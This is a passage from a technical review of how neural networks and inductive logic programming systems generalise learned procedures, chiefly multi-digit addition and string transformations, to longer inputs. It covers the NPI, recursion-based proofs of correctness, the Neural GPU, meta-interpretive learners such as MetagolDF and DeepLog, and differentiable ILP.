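The reason is probably how much the LSTM has to store in each version. In the easy version, it can write a digit for each column and then keep only the carry, which takes one bit however long the numbers are. In the stacked version, it writes nothing until it has read all the input, and then it has to start with the leftmost digit. By that point it must have the whole sum in memory, and two *n*-digit numbers have almost 2 × 10ⁿ possible sums. The memory required grows with every column, while the hidden state stays the same size.

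Reed and de Freitas similarly conclude that what matters is "locality of computation", meaning that each operation needs only nearby information. The NPI has to learn to keep its pointers in step, but it doesn't have to learn which digits belong together, because the pad already lines up the two numbers. The easy LSTM also receives its digits already paired. Kaiser and Sutskever avoided this layout because a simple machine with a few states can add numbers presented this way. The results show that an ordinary LSTM, trained only on sums and answers, can add numbers about 100 times as long as the NPI's longest training sums if the digits are already lined up. Neither result shows a network working out the alignment for itself.

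### Taking length out of the problem

In the original NPI, ADD is a loop that calls ADD1 and LSHIFT for each column, starting with the units, and its hidden state persists from one column to the next. The hidden state could therefore come to depend on how many columns have been processed, so a network that is correct at column 5,000 might still make an error at column 5,001.

Cai, Shin and Song (2017), in *Making Neural Programming Architectures Generalize via Recursion*, removed this possibility by changing the traces. In the new traces, ADD handles one column, moves left and then calls itself. Every call starts with a hidden state of zeros, so the network keeps no record of the columns it has finished. After one column of a 5,000-digit sum, it is in the same position as at the start of a 4,999-digit sum that begins with a carry. The architecture already allowed a program to call itself,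 although Reed and de Freitas had not used this. Cai and colleagues also added a symbol for the end of a number, which they found the network needed in order to stop properly.

The recursive and looping versions both learned from 200 traces of sums with at most 3 digits. Both then added correctly at every length tested, up to 5,000 digits, which is more than 1,600 times the longest training length.

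Recursion did make a difference when the training data was cut to five one-digit sums. The recursive network could add long numbers made up of column sums it had seen, such as 822 + 233, because 8 + 2 and 2 + 3 were among the five. The looping network failed on long sums of this kind. Five sums can't teach the whole addition table, and the recursive network wasn't tested on column sums it hadn't seen, such as 7 + 6. But the trial separates knowing the table from being able to repeat a step, which tests of addition usually measure together. The recursive network could repeat a step any number of times while knowing only a few entries of the table.

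### A finite check that covers every length

Recursion also makes it possible to prove that a trained network adds correctly. Cai and colleagues state what has to be shown as follows (in slightly simplified notation):

for every i in V, M(i) = P(i)

Here *i* is a sequence of inputs that the network could receive during one program call, and V is the set of such sequences that valid sums can produce. M(i) is the network's next step, and P(i) is the correct program's next step.

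With the looping version, V is infinite, because a call to ADD takes more steps the longer the numbers are. With the recursive version, each call takes a fixed number of steps and involves only two neighbouring columns, so V is finite. If the network handles every possible pair of neighbouring columns correctly and starts every call from the same blank state, it must handle every column correctly in a sum of any length.

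The check for addition used 20,181 sums, and the trained network passed on all of them. Cai and colleagues give no breakdown of this number, but it fits the table of 200 cases for column addition. Each of those cases can have any of 100 digit pairs in the column to its left, which makes 20,000. The other 181 would be cases where the numbers end, made up of 100 pairs of single digits and 81 pairs of non-zero leading digits that receive a carry. The check assumes the two numbers are equally long and have no leading zeros. Cai and colleagues say a somewhat larger set of sums would remove both assumptions.

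The 200 training traces can have contained at most 400 of the 20,000 pairs of neighbouring digit columns, so the network must have got at least 98% of the pairs right without having seen them. The check also covers columns that pass on a carry, so it shows that the network gets sums such as 555…55 + 444…45, in which one carry crosses the whole number, right at any length. Random tests could not show the same for the Neural GPU. Checking 999…9 + 1 would need the larger set, because its two numbers differ in length.

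A long test is a poor substitute for a proof like this. Papazov and colleagues show that no algorithm can take any two controllers that read and write on an unlimited grid and return a length L such that, if the controllers behave alike on all inputs up to L, they behave alike on all inputs. Cai and colleagues avoid this problem because they know the structure of the program and can show that each call is short.

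Their proof applies to one trained network with fixed weights. It doesn't guarantee that training will produce another network that passes. *Recent Advances in Neural Program Synthesis* (2018) lists the NPI among the models that need many random restarts to find suitable starting weights.

### Sorting, where the loops failed

Recursion mattered much more for bubble sort, which sweeps through a list, swapping neighbours that are in the wrong order, then returns to the start and sweeps again. Reed and de Freitas trained an NPI on lists of up to 20 digits, and it sorted lists of up to about 60. On longer lists, its pointers moved the wrong number of steps across the list. Ordinary LSTMs trained on the same 1,216 lists failed on lists longer than 25 digits.

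Cai and colleagues trained three versions on 100 traces of lists with at most two elements. The first used only loops. In the second, the main program called itself, but the sweeps were still loops. In the third, which was fully recursive, the sweep and the return to the start also called themselves. They tested each version on 30 random lists of each length.

| Version | 2 elements | 3 elements | 4 elements | 8, 20 or 90 elements |
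|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loops only | 100% | 6.7% | 10% | 0% |
| Main program recursive | 100% | 23% | 10% | 0% |
| Fully recursive | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The looping network received a special symbol when a pointer ran off the end of the list, so it could have used that symbol to decide when to stop. But in training, stopping at the end symbol and stopping after the usual number of steps gave the same result, and the network seems to have learned something closer to the step-counting rule. In another experiment, with a slightly different input, the looping version was trained on lists of six and seven elements. It sorted 86.7% of lists of length 7 but only 6.7% of lists of length 8, just beyond the training lengths. This supports the suggestion by Cai and colleagues that looping networks pick up irrelevant features of the training examples, such as their length.

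It is less clear why looping was good enough for addition. The addition traces covered inputs of several lengths, while the bubble-sort traces hardly varied in input length. This difference may have made counting a worse strategy for addition.

### Do the traces give the answer away?

One could object that a network trained on traces hasn't discovered how to add, because it was shown how. Evans and Grefenstette make a similar point in a footnote, calling the traces a "much richer training signal" than input-output pairs.

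The researchers gave the NPI much of the procedure for addition, including the pad, the carry row, the order of work, and the division of the task into ADD1, CARRY and LSHIFT. The NPI had to learn which digit to write in each case, when to carry and when to stop. For the later system, Cai and colleagues also wrote the recursion into the traces, and they name learning it without such help as future work. Their recursive trace supplies the form of the solution, much as the tail-recursion metarule does for Metagol.

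Even so, traces of a few short inputs do not determine the algorithm. All three bubble-sort networks learned from the same comparisons, swaps and pointer moves, and only the grouping of these actions into program calls differed. Two of the three still failed on lists of three elements. For a clearer example, Papazov and colleagues constructed a controller for binary addition that reproduces every step of the correct one on all numbers of up to 3 digits but stops too early on longer numbers. It needs only 14 internal states, compared with 11 for the correct controller. No quantity of 3-digit traces could rule it out, so a network that learns from such traces and succeeds at 5,000 digits does so partly because of its inductive bias. In their experiments, five of six networks large enough to represent the faulty controller still passed every test up to 5,000 digits.

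Later work also shows that networks can learn without some of the NPI's supervision. In *Neural Program Lattices*, Li, Tarlow and colleagues (2017) trained an NPI-like network mostly on lists of elementary actions, with no record of which subprogram each action belonged to. They added a few full traces because infinitely many sets of subprograms could explain the same actions. The network performed about as well as the NPI on addition.

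Papazov and colleagues left out subprograms and did not give their network a pad with the digits lined up. The two numbers started side by side in one row, and the network could look at only one cell at a time, so it had to move back and forth between matching digits. It takes 50,070,010 steps to add two 5,000-digit numbers made entirely of 9s. An NPI would need about 40,000 elementary actions, by the same count as for 96 + 125. The difference gives some idea of how much work the NPI's four pointers save. Papazov's network also had to learn to match up the digits, although the traces showed it how.

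Networks can learn without demonstrations, but unreliably. Zaremba, Mikolov and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Simple Algorithms from Examples*, trained networks to move over a grid of digits, either by showing them the correct actions or by rewarding correct output. With rewards alone, a standard learning method failed on most of their tasks until they modified it. *Improving Policy Gradient by Exploring Under-appreciated Rewards* (2016) also used only rewards, with training sequences of at most 33 characters. Of 60 networks trained on addition with its new method, five made no observed mistakes on numbers of up to 2,000 digits. A network can therefore find a procedure that works on long random sums without seeing a trace, but the low success rate suggests that traces help largely by making learning more reliable.

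### The claim against its two sources

Neither of the two papers that Cropper and colleagues cite for the claim trains a network on 10-digit sums and tests it on 20-digit and 100-digit ones. Reed and de Freitas trained some networks on 10-digit sums, but they tested them on 10-digit sums too. A network trained only on addition got 100% of the sums right, and one that also learned to sort lists and rotate 3D car models got 97%.

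Both papers report that their main system (for the Neural GPU, the best of many runs) succeeded on sums at least 100 times as long as those in training. The networks that failed at addition in these papers were the ones used for comparison: the plain and stacked LSTMs in one, and the LSTM with attention and the stack-augmented network in the other. The Neural GPU does have trouble with long carries, but that finding comes from the 2016 follow-up, which the survey does not cite for this point.

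The main text of the NPI paper may have contributed to the misunderstanding. It reports results on longer inputs only for bubble sort, where the NPI does break down at about three times the training length. The addition result is at the end of the appendix. The claim would be roughly right for sorting with the original NPI.

For addition, only a narrower version of the claim holds. An LSTM that learns only from sums and answers tends to fail soon after its training lengths, or even within them, if it has to pair up distant digits or hold a whole sum in memory. The two papers document this weakness of a common kind of network well, but they don't support extending it to neural systems in general. In 2017, Cai and colleagues published a network with a proof of correctness for every length. Evans and Grefenstette first made the claim that same year, and the survey repeated it four years later.

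## Logic programs learned from a single example

The other half of the claim is that ILP systems often learn from a single example. The two sources for this, one on text strings and one on images, both use *meta-interpretive learning*, which turns the proof of an example into a program. This method can produce recursive programs that work on inputs of any length. But neither paper tests longer inputs, and much of what makes the programs general was in the system before it was given the example.

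### How a proof becomes a program

Prolog is a programming language whose programs are sets of logical rules, like the last-letter program in the first section. A Prolog system runs a program by trying to prove a goal from its rules. A meta-interpretive learner works in the same way, but it can also use metarules, in which the predicate names are still open. Lin, Dechter and colleagues (2014), in *Bias reformulation for one-shot function induction*, illustrate the method with the *chain* metarule:

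P(x,y) ← Q(x,z), R(z,y)

In the illustration, the background knowledge is that Mary is Lisa's sister, Lisa is Harry's parent, Jane is Jack's sister, and Jack is Emma's parent. The two examples to explain are that Mary is Harry's aunt and that Jane is Emma's aunt.

1. The learner tries to prove aunt(mary, harry). None of the facts says this, so the learner matches the goal with the left-hand side of the chain metarule. P becomes *aunt*, x becomes Mary and y becomes Harry.
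2. The learner now needs a predicate Q that links Mary to some person z, and a predicate R that links z to Harry. The facts provide *sister* for Q, Lisa for z and *parent* for R, which completes the proof.
3. The learner saves the three predicate names as chain(aunt, sister, parent) and forgets the people. Put back into the metarule, the names give aunt(x,y) ← sister(x,z), parent(z,y).
4. For the second example, the learner tries the saved rule first. It works, with Jack as z, so no new rule is necessary.

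The learner generalises in step 3. The rule applies to everyone because the metarule contains variables for people and the learner saves only the names of predicates. Marcus argued that ordinary networks lack an operation over variables. In a meta-interpretive learner, the user supplies one in the metarule.

One example would have been enough here, but only because there are too few facts to support a rival rule.

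When no known predicate completes the proof, the learner can invent one by replacing Q or R with a new name and using another metarule to prove the new goal. Given facts about fathers and mothers and asked to learn *ancestor*, an earlier version of Lin and colleagues' system invented *parent*. Invention could continue forever without a limit, so the learner looks for a program with one clause (a single rule or fact), then two, and so on up to a maximum.

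Lin and colleagues' version, MetagolDF, adds two restrictions. First, each call in a recursive rule must work on something lower in a fixed ordering than the call before, which guarantees that the program stops. Second, MetagolDF learns only functions, so it rejects any program that gives more than one output for the training input. This test largely replaces negative examples. For instance, it would reject the faulty last-letter program, which returns every letter of "logic".

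### Tidying up names in a spreadsheet

Lin and colleagues tested MetagolDF on spreadsheet tasks, such as turning "miKe dwIGHT" into "Mike Dwight". They collected 30 tasks, with five input–output pairs each, and kept the 17 that they judged learnable with their *primitives*, the operations in the starting library. For each task, MetagolDF learned a program from one pair, and the researchers tested it on the other four. They limited programs to five clauses to keep the search from taking too long.

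The researchers gave the same 17 tasks to people and to FlashFill, an Excel feature that also generalises from one example. Half of the people saw the original text, and the other half saw a cyphered version, which replaced letters with other letters and digits with other digits. MetagolDF's primitives treat all letters alike, so the cypher does not affect it.

| | Plain text | Cyphered text |
|---|---|---|
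| People | 74% | 87% |
| FlashFill | 76% | 72% |
| MetagolDF | about 61% | about 61% |

Lin and colleagues write that MetagolDF approaches the level of FlashFill and people. That seems generous, since on cyphered text it was 11 points behind FlashFill and 26 behind people. The choice of tasks also favoured MetagolDF, and the researchers say they cannot generalise from it. If MetagolDF had failed completely on the other 13 tasks, its average over all 30 would have been about 35%.

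A single pair can also be misleading. MetagolDF learned from the pair "mary gelman" and "Mary Gelman" to capitalise the first letter of each word and copy the rest, which gives the wrong answer for "miKe dwIGHT". Most people avoided this mistake, presumably because they know how names are written.

The contents of the library matter most for length generalisation. Some of its nine primitives handle one character, and others handle a whole run of characters. One that handles a run is *make_lowercase*, a recursive program the researchers wrote, which converts every letter up to the next non-letter. A learned program that calls it will therefore work on names of any length, but MetagolDF did not have to learn the part that deals with length.

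The accuracy figures fit this reading. MetagolDF scored 61.2% when it could create its own recursive rules and 60.6% when it could not, so these rules made little difference. In a separate trial, Lin and colleagues supplied only primitives that change single characters. MetagolDF reconstructed recursive operations such as *make_lowercase*, but its accuracy reached only about 40%. This lower score is better evidence of length generalisation, because the system learned how to repeat a step instead of being given a primitive that did so.

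### One labelled image and several others

The survey's other source for one-shot learning, the 2018 paper on images, describes a system that learned to tell which side the light came from in pictures of the Moon and of micro-organisms. It learned the rule from one labelled image. Conventional classifiers needed about 100 images to outperform it on the Moon pictures. On the micro-organism pictures, only one classifier outperformed it, even with more than 30 images.

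However, the system learned only the final rule from the single image. The researchers had also given it definitions of circles and ellipses, and a detector for object edges, trained on five images with the objects marked. They chose one of the system's settings by testing rules learned from one image on the rest of the training images. This is legitimate background knowledge, but it means the system as a whole learned from more than a single example.

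The image task has no equivalent of adding longer numbers. The string experiments come closer, but Lin and colleagues did not measure accuracy at different lengths. So neither source shows what happens when the input is much longer than the training example.

### What a larger library costs

If the results depend so much on the primitives, a user might simply supply a lot of them and let the system choose. Lin and colleagues show why this is difficult. The chain metarule has three open names, and *p* predicates can fill them in p³ ways. With *m* metarules of this kind, there are at most m × p³ possible clauses. A program of *n* clauses is a selection of *n* of these, so

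number of candidate programs ≤ (m × p³)ⁿ

Here are the figures for one metarule, with a library of 10 predicates and one of 62:

| Clauses in the program | 10 predicates | 62 predicates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 238,328 |
| 2 | 1 million | 57 billion |
| 3 | 1 billion | 1.4 × 10¹⁶ |
| 5 | 10¹⁵ | 7.7 × 10²⁶ |

At a million programs per second, checking every five-clause program would take about 32 years with 10 predicates and 24 trillion years with 62. The formula gives an upper limit, and a learner that builds its program from a proof never tests most of the candidates. Still, the number of programs grows exponentially with the number of clauses, which is why Lin and colleagues stopped at five.

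### From "alice" to any word

A later system, DeepLog, can handle a library of 62 primitives. Muggleton (2023), in *Hypothesizing an algorithm from one example*, introduces it with a puzzle from an intelligence test: if "alice" becomes "ECILA", what does "bert" become? Most people would reverse the word and capitalise it, giving "TREB". DeepLog learned a program that does this from the "alice" pair alone, in less than a second.

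DeepLog first searches for the shortest sequence of primitives that turns "alice" into "ECILA". The sequence creates an empty output list, then takes each of the five letters in turn, capitalises it and puts it at the front of the list. Finally, it returns the list. These 17 steps amount to an execution trace. Reed and de Freitas had to give the NPI its traces, whereas DeepLog finds one by searching its library. The search also shows which few of the 62 primitives are relevant.

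DeepLog then turns the trace into rules, using only the chain metarule. Each chain rule joins two operations, so simply listing the 17 steps would take 16 clauses. DeepLog looks for a shorter program and finds one with five. With more readable names, it looks like this:

```
reverse_upper(X, Y) :- start_output(X, Z), next_letter(Z, Y).
next_letter(X, Y) :- take_letter(X, Z), convert(Z, Y).
convert(X, Y) :- capitalise(X, Z), place(Z, Y).
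place(X, Y) :- put_in_front(X, Z), return_output(Z, Y).
place(X, Y) :- put_in_front(X, Z), next_letter(Z, Y).
```

The last two rules both put a letter at the front of the output. One then returns the result, and the other repeats the process for the next letter. This recursion lets the same five clauses handle a word of any length.

DeepLog could find the loop because "alice" goes through it five times. The pair "a" and "A" would not have shown any repetition, or even that the word should be reversed. One example can be enough if it is long enough to contain the pattern. Counting examples can therefore be misleading, because a single 20-digit sum contains 20 worked columns.

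Muggleton built up the library while working on 57 different problems. It covers characters, lists, stacks, numbers, positions in space, chess and family relations, so it was not made for this puzzle, but it does contain exactly the stack operations that make reversing a word easy. Muggleton assumes that the examples contain no errors and that the primitives are correct and complete. Completeness is a strong assumption, because it means the library already contains every basic operation the solution needs.

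### What the error bound leaves open

Muggleton also offers a mathematical explanation of why one example can be enough. It depends on the *generality* of a program H, written g(H), which is the chance that a randomly drawn pair of input and output satisfies it. After *m* examples, the most probable program is the one with the lowest value of

size(H) + m × ln g(H)

The size of a program is −ln of its probability before any examples, so programs with a higher initial probability count as smaller. The other term favours specific programs. For example, the pair "alice" and "ECILA" satisfies both "any word goes with any other word" and "reverse and capitalise", but it is much stronger evidence for the second rule, because almost any pair would satisfy the first and very few would satisfy the second.

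Let T be the target, the program that the learner is supposed to find. Muggleton shows that a learner with this preference has, after one example,

expected error ≤ 4.66 × g(T)

The error is the chance that the learned program and the target disagree about a random pair. When the target's generality, g(T), is 0.01 or less, the expected error is below 5%. Muggleton puts the generality of the "alice" program at about 1 in 7,740, which gives an expected accuracy of more than 99.94%.

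That value comes from the program DeepLog learned, since a learner does not know the target. Another of Muggleton's examples shows how the calculation goes. DeepLog learned to recognise strings that begin with "ab", continue with any number of repetitions of "cdef" and end with "gh". The calculation gives each building block of the program a generality of 1/6. The part after "ab" either consists of "g" and "h" or adds one more "cdef" and starts again, so its generality *w* satisfies

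w = (1/6 × 1/6) + (1/6 × w)

This gives w = 1/30. The letters "a" and "b" each multiply it by another 1/6, so the whole program has a generality of 1/1,080. This figure is calculated from the program's structure, not measured by checking how often real strings satisfy it.

The resulting accuracy figures are less impressive than they look, because nearly all random pairs are wrong answers. A program that memorised "alice" and "ECILA" and rejected every other pair would err only on the target's other correct pairs, so its error would be less than g(T), well inside the bound. For a target with a generality of 1 in 7,740, the program would be more than 99.98% accurate without being able to reverse a second word. In the lecture slides *Hypothesising an Algorithm from One Example*, Muggleton (2024) notes "Expected accuracy below default" beside the result.

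The bound also guarantees very little about accuracy on longer inputs. The probabilities of all possible pairs must add up to 1, so very long words can have only a tiny share. If words of more than 30 letters make up one draw in 10,000, a program could get all of them wrong and lose only 0.01 percentage points of accuracy. The Neural GPU's failures on long carries went unnoticed for a similar reason.

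A better reason to trust DeepLog's program on long words is that a person can read it and prove that it works. After *k* rounds, the output list contains the first *k* letters, capitalised and in reverse order. This is true when *k* is 0, because the list is empty. Each round capitalises the next letter and puts it at the front, so it stays true however long the word is. The proof takes a few sentences, whereas Cai and colleagues needed thousands of test sums for their network. It assumes that the primitives work as their names suggest.

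### Does the library do the work?

One objection is that these systems can learn from one example because their users have already done most of the work by selecting background knowledge by hand for the problem, to stop the systems from generalising too far. Patsantzis (2025) makes this criticism in *Self-Supervised Inductive Logic Programming*, naming Lin and colleagues' paper among others.

The drop from 61% to about 40% with weaker primitives supports the objection. So do experiments in *Relational Decomposition for Program Synthesis* (Hocquette and Cropper, 2024), which gave Popper several kinds of background knowledge and up to an hour per task. With operations based on Lin and colleagues' design for strings, Popper scored 79% on string tasks, but 2% on tasks with lists of numbers and 0% on two sets of puzzles with coloured pixels.

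Hocquette and Cropper's own version used much more general knowledge, mainly addition and comparison. It described each input and output by position, so that "lion" became four facts: l is at position 1, i at position 2, and so on. To insert an "a" in second place, Popper learned three rules:

- Before position 2, copy the letter at the same position.
- At position 2, write "a".
- After position 2, copy the letter one place to the left.

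These rules work for words of any length without recursion, because the position is a variable. With this representation, Popper scored 71% on strings, 52% on lists, and 69% and 22% on the two sets of pixel puzzles. General knowledge lowered the string score by 8 points but made the system far more useful on the other tasks. Popper still struggled with, for example, a puzzle about finding the most common colour, because it had no way to count.

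These results came from several training pairs per task rather than one, and each pair supplied more than one logical example. Turning "lion" into "laion" gives five positive examples, one for each letter of the output. With a 26-letter alphabet, it also gives 125 negative examples, one for each wrong letter at each position.

### Knowledge that the system can reuse or learn

The usual reply to the objection is that background knowledge can be reused across tasks. Evans and Grefenstette point out that a user can copy a learned logic program into the knowledge base before the next training session. MetagolDF did this automatically. It worked on all 17 tasks together, starting with those that needed only one clause, and could reuse what it had learned. One task needed only one clause instead of the five it would have needed from scratch. The system therefore had 17 examples in all, one per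 task.

In *One-shot induction and Bias reformulation*, Muggleton (2024) describes a system that learned a five-clause program for extracting "Brent Harold" from an email address in 9.3 seconds. When the system had first learned to turn "james" into "James." with a full stop, it learned the email task in 3.1 seconds and needed only four clauses, because it could reuse an operation that capitalises a word.

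The formula for the number of programs shows why saving one clause helps so much. With one metarule and 10 predicates, there are 10¹⁵ five-clause programs. If an eleventh predicate makes a four-clause solution possible, the number falls to 11¹², or about 3 × 10¹², roughly 320 times fewer. But if the new predicate is useless, the number of five-clause programs roughly quadruples. Learned knowledge is therefore valuable only if enough of it is relevant to later tasks. MetagolDF kept everything it learned, and Lin and colleagues call the resulting growth their most important open problem. Ten years later, Muggleton's slides still list as future work the question of when a large learned library helps and when it hinders.

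General metarules are another way to reduce the user's work. Patsantzis's system, Poker, uses a small set of metarules that can express any *context-free grammar*, a type of grammar that allows nesting, as in balanced brackets. In one demonstration, the target was strings with some number of 1s followed by the same number of 0s. Poker received three labelled examples (10, 1100 and 111000), 30 unlabelled strings and no negative examples. The grammar it learned amounts to two rules:

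- 10 is a valid string.
- A 1, followed by a valid string, followed by a 0, is also valid.

This grammar covers strings of any length. Poker correctly accepted an unlabelled string with nine 1s and nine 0s, three times as long as the longest labelled example.

With metarules this general, positive examples alone cannot exclude the rule "accept everything". Poker solves this by generating its own negative examples. It first treats a new string as invalid and removes every candidate grammar that accepts it. If the remaining grammars no longer accept the labelled examples, Poker treats the string as valid instead. In tests on six languages, it made fewer mistakes as it generated more strings, and with enough strings it learned correct grammars. However, Patsantzis had to derive the metarules by hand and writes that there is no known way to automate this.

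Without negative examples, a logic-based learner can make the same kind of mistake as a network. Benterki, Vain and colleagues (2026), in *ALBI*, report that Popper found programs to fit all 30 of their benchmark tasks, ten of which were program synthesis. One of the 30, which had no negative examples, was to learn a method for working out which memory locations a computer program's pointers can refer to. Popper's solution was a set of logical rules, but it relied on coincidences in the data and, according to Benterki and colleagues, would fail on larger programs.

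Benterki and colleagues' own system uses a language model to propose rules and Prolog to check them. It also solved all 30 tasks, without the limits on program size that Popper's users set. It still solved them when meaningless labels replaced the predicate names, which suggests that the models were not just guessing from the names. The system received the same background knowledge as Popper for each task, but the language model's training replaced some of the hand-made restrictions. *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors* (2026) also takes its inductive bias from a language model. Its method chooses each new input to query so that the resulting example rules out as many wrong programs as possible.

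Another approach is to teach the system background knowledge in stages. In *Learning Compositional Symbolic Task Rules from Demonstrations with Inductive Logic Programming* (2026), Popper learns rules for robot tasks from a list of targets ordered by the user, and later rules can build on earlier ones. Learning the whole task at once would require such broad background knowledge that the search would become difficult or impossible.

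Magiera, Wiebel-Herboth and Jäkel (2026), in *Teaching a Minimalist Machine to Discover Recursive Programs for Arithmetic*, go further and start with an empty knowledge base. Their system has a few templates for facts and one general template for rules, with two conditions and at most three variables. It needs no separate template for recursion, because a rule can use the predicate it is defining. The system learned a long series of predicates, from picking out part of a pair to basic arithmetic, and added each one to its library. By the end, it was testing around 100,000 candidates for some new rules, partly because the library had grown. This is good evidence that a system can learn its own primitives. But people had to choose the predicates, put them in order and provide positive and negative examples of each, which Magiera and colleagues acknowledge moves much of the hard work from the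 learner to the teacher.

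## What logic-based systems have learned about addition itself

No logic-based system appears to have been tested as the survey describes for neural networks, by learning addition from short sums alone and then adding much longer numbers. The closest systems learned one part of addition and were given the rest as background knowledge. No system appears to have learned column addition from a single sum either. A short sum doesn't contain enough information for a system to learn it from scratch.

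### What one sum can teach

Column addition needs the table of 200 cases and a way to repeat the same step in every column. A sum of two *n*-digit numbers has *n* columns, so it contains at most *n* of the 200 cases. A random 20-digit sum contains about 19 different cases, because a case sometimes repeats. A learner with no prior knowledge of digits would have no evidence about the other 181. Seeing every case would take about 1,200 random columns on average, or about 60 sums of 20 digits.

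In principle, a single sum of two 200-digit numbers could give a learner the whole addition table, with each case appearing exactly once. Of the 100 cases with no incoming carry, 45 produce a carry, and of the 100 cases with an incoming carry, 45 do not. Because these numbers are equal, all 200 cases can be arranged so that each column's outgoing carry matches the next column's incoming carry. But a learner that simply stored the table would need 200 separate facts, whereas Lin and colleagues limited their programs to five clauses.

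### The program a learner would have to find

Things are much easier if the user supplies the table as a predicate, here called *column*. Suppose that numbers are lists of digits with the units first, and that each ends with an extra zero to leave room for a final carry, so that 58 is [8, 5, 0]. Two rules are then enough:

```
add([], [], 0, []).
add([A|As], [B|Bs], Carry, [Digit|Digits]) :-
    column(A, B, Carry, Digit, NewCarry),
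    add(As, Bs, NewCarry, Digits).
```

The notation [A|As] means a list with A as its first element and As as the rest. The lower rule looks up one column, writes the digit and applies itself to the remaining columns with the new carry. For 58 + 67, it writes 5 and carries 1, writes 2 and carries 1, then writes 1 and carries 0. The upper rule stops the program when no columns are left. The answer is [5, 2, 1], which is 125 with its digits in reverse order.

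To see why this works at every length, let *a* and *b* be the units digits, *x* and *y* the numbers formed by the other digits, and *c* the incoming carry. The table gives a digit *d* and a new carry *c′* such that a + b + c = d + 10c′. Therefore

(10x + a) + (10y + b) + c = d + 10(x + y + c′)

The program writes *d* and leaves x + y + c′ for the next call, which has one column fewer. So if the program is right for *n* columns, it is also right for *n* + 1. It is right for zero columns, where there is nothing to add, so it is right for any number of columns, with no special treatment for long carries.

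A system could learn this program from a single well-chosen sum. The recursive program has four atoms, while a rule without recursion, which looks up each column separately, needs *n* + 1 atoms for *n* columns. The two are equally long for 058 + 067, which has three columns. With four or more columns the recursive program is shorter, so a system that prefers short programs and cannot just store the example would favor it. The sum would also have to include carries, because otherwise a program that ignored them would fit equally well.

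### Learning to count

A learner doesn't need to see all 200 cases if it can work some of them out, for instance by counting. Evans and Grefenstette's paper, the first to compare the two kinds of learner on 100-digit sums, introduced a system called differentiable ILP. It learned several rules based on counting, but it could not learn addition. The system needs so much memory that they limited it to predicates with at most two arguments, and "A plus B equals C" has three.

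Differentiable ILP generates every rule that fits the user's templates and uses adjustable weights to choose among them. Facts have truth values between 0 and 1, and the system computes "and" by multiplying them. It applies the weighted rules for a fixed number of steps, compares the conclusions with the labelled examples and adjusts the weights by gradient descent. The rules that end up with large weights form a readable logic program.

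The system learned even numbers from a definition of zero, the successor of each number up to 10, and labels for the numbers 0 to 10. It learned that 0 is even, and that any number two more than an even number is even. It had to invent the predicate for "two more" itself. Evans and Grefenstette also taught it two rules from the game Fizz-Buzz. It learned "Fizz" (multiples of 3) from the numbers 0 to 6, then "Buzz" (multiples of 5) from the numbers 0 to 9, with "two more" and "three more" from the Fizz program as background knowledge.

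Success depended on the random starting weights, as it does for the Neural GPU. Over 200 runs, the system always learned "less than", but it learned even numbers using "two more" in only 48.5% of runs, Fizz in 10% and Buzz in 14%.

Evans and Grefenstette argue that this unreliability matters little, because a user can keep the run with the lowest training error. The rules cannot mention particular numbers, so in their words the system is "doomed to generalise". Being able to choose by training error would be an advantage over the Neural GPU, where finding a good network meant testing many of them on long sums. But a general rule can still be wrong. The only multiples of 5 in the Buzz examples are 0 and 5. The intended program accepts 0 and any number five more than a Buzz number. An equally short program accepts only 0 and the number five more than zero. It fits all ten examples but fails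 at 10, so training error cannot distinguish it from the intended program. The Fizz examples rule out the equivalent mistake because they include 6.

The system copes with wrong labels much better than standard ILP, which cannot find the intended program if even one example is mislabelled. With 10% of labels wrong, its error was still zero on four of six tasks. With 20% wrong, the mean squared error ranged from 0.005 for "less than" to 0.171 for a family relationship.

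Another experiment tested whether the system could fill in missing cases. Evans and Grefenstette showed it pairs of handwritten digits, labelled only by whether the left digit was less than the right one. They withheld some pairs of numbers, so that the system might see images of 2 with 3 and of 3 with 4, but never of 2 with 4. A conventional network did worse as they withheld more pairs. Differentiable ILP still performed well with 70% of the pairs withheld, although some runs failed however many pairs were withheld. One of its solutions was that a number is less than its successor, and that if X is less than Z and Z is less than Y, then X is less than Y. A network already trained to read digits with 98% accuracy processed the images, so the system had to learn only the relation. The experiment tested new combinations of familiar numbers, not longer inputs, but a learner with an incomplete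 addition table would need to fill gaps in the same way.

### Addition by counting

*Learning Algorithms via Neural Logic Networks* (2019) introduced a related system without the two-argument limit, and it did learn addition. This system has a weight for each atom that a rule might contain, instead of choosing among complete rules. A follow-up, *Inductive Logic Programming via Differentiable Deep Neural Logic Networks* (2019), gives the formula for combining a rule's conditions:

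truth of all the conditions = product of (1 − m(1 − x)) over all atoms

Here *x* is the truth value of an atom and *m* is its weight. If *m* is 0, the factor is 1 and the atom has no effect. If *m* is 1, the factor is *x* and the atom is a full condition of the rule.

The system received facts about zero, equality and adding 1, along with positive and negative examples of sums, all using the numbers 0 to 5. It found these two rules, written here with clearer names:

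```
add(A, B, C) :- zero(B), equal(A, C).
add(A, B, C) :- add(A, D, E), next(D, B), next(E, C).
```

The first rule means that adding 0 changes nothing. The second means that if A + D = E, then adding one more than D to A gives one more than E. (The published version has the arguments of the last condition reversed, which would make the program subtract.) The system then learned multiplication, using addition as background knowledge.

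These rules are correct for all whole numbers, but they don't use digits. Adding B takes B steps, so at a billion steps per second, adding a 20-digit number could take about 3,000 years. *Learning Algorithms via Neural Logic Networks* nevertheless contrasts ILP with Kaiser and Sutskever's Neural GPU, whose performance it describes as dropping significantly on larger problems. The best Neural GPU made no errors on random 2,000-bit sums, which involve numbers far too large for a program to add by counting.

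But counting is fast enough for single digits, so a system could learn the digit table this way and then use it in the column program. Magiera and colleagues' 2026 system learned basic arithmetic starting from an empty knowledge base, which suggests that learning in stages is feasible, although people had to choose the stages. Older ILP systems may also have learned to add by counting, perhaps from fewer examples, since Aha, Lapointe and colleagues were already working on learning from little data in 1994 (*Inverting Implication with Small Training Sets*).

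### Learning the table with the procedure supplied

Of these systems, DeepProbLog came closest to learning column addition. It is a logic programming language in which neural networks supply the probabilities of some facts. Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues (2019) wrote a DeepProbLog program that works through the columns from right to left and passes each carry to the next column. They left two gaps for neural networks to fill, the output digit and the new carry. The networks were trained on 512 sums with their answers, but never saw the correct carries for individual columns.

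The design came from *Programming with a Differentiable Forth Interpreter* (2016), in which networks fill gaps in programs in the language Forth. Both systems got every test sum right at length 64 after training at length 2, 4 or 8. In the Forth experiments, length counts the digits of both numbers, so length 64 means two 32-digit numbers. With training at length 2, the extrapolation factor is at least 32.

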